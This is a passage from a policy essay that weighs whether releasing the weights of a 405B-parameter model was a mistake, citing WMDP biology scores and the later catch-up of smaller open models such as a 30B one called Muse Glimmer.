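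These results don't mean that releasing the 405B model was a mistake. An 85% score on WMDP doesn't show that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and nobody has published a test of the 405B like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The decision also depends on benefits that none of these experiments measured, such as privacy for people who run the model themselves and less dependence on a few companies.

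Withholding the weights would also have helped for only a limited time. Two years after the 405B model came out, Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on WMDP biology with 30 billion weights, and two rival models of about that size scored 85.9% and 84.8%. The test conditions may differ, and WMDP covers only part of what matters, but on this measure a model that runs on a laptop has caught up with one more than 13 times its size. An attacker can now fine-tune a small model instead of the 405B one, for much less money. A two-year delay may still be worthwhile if others use it to prepare, for instance by improving defences against biological threats, but a developer can choose that delay only before it releases the weights.
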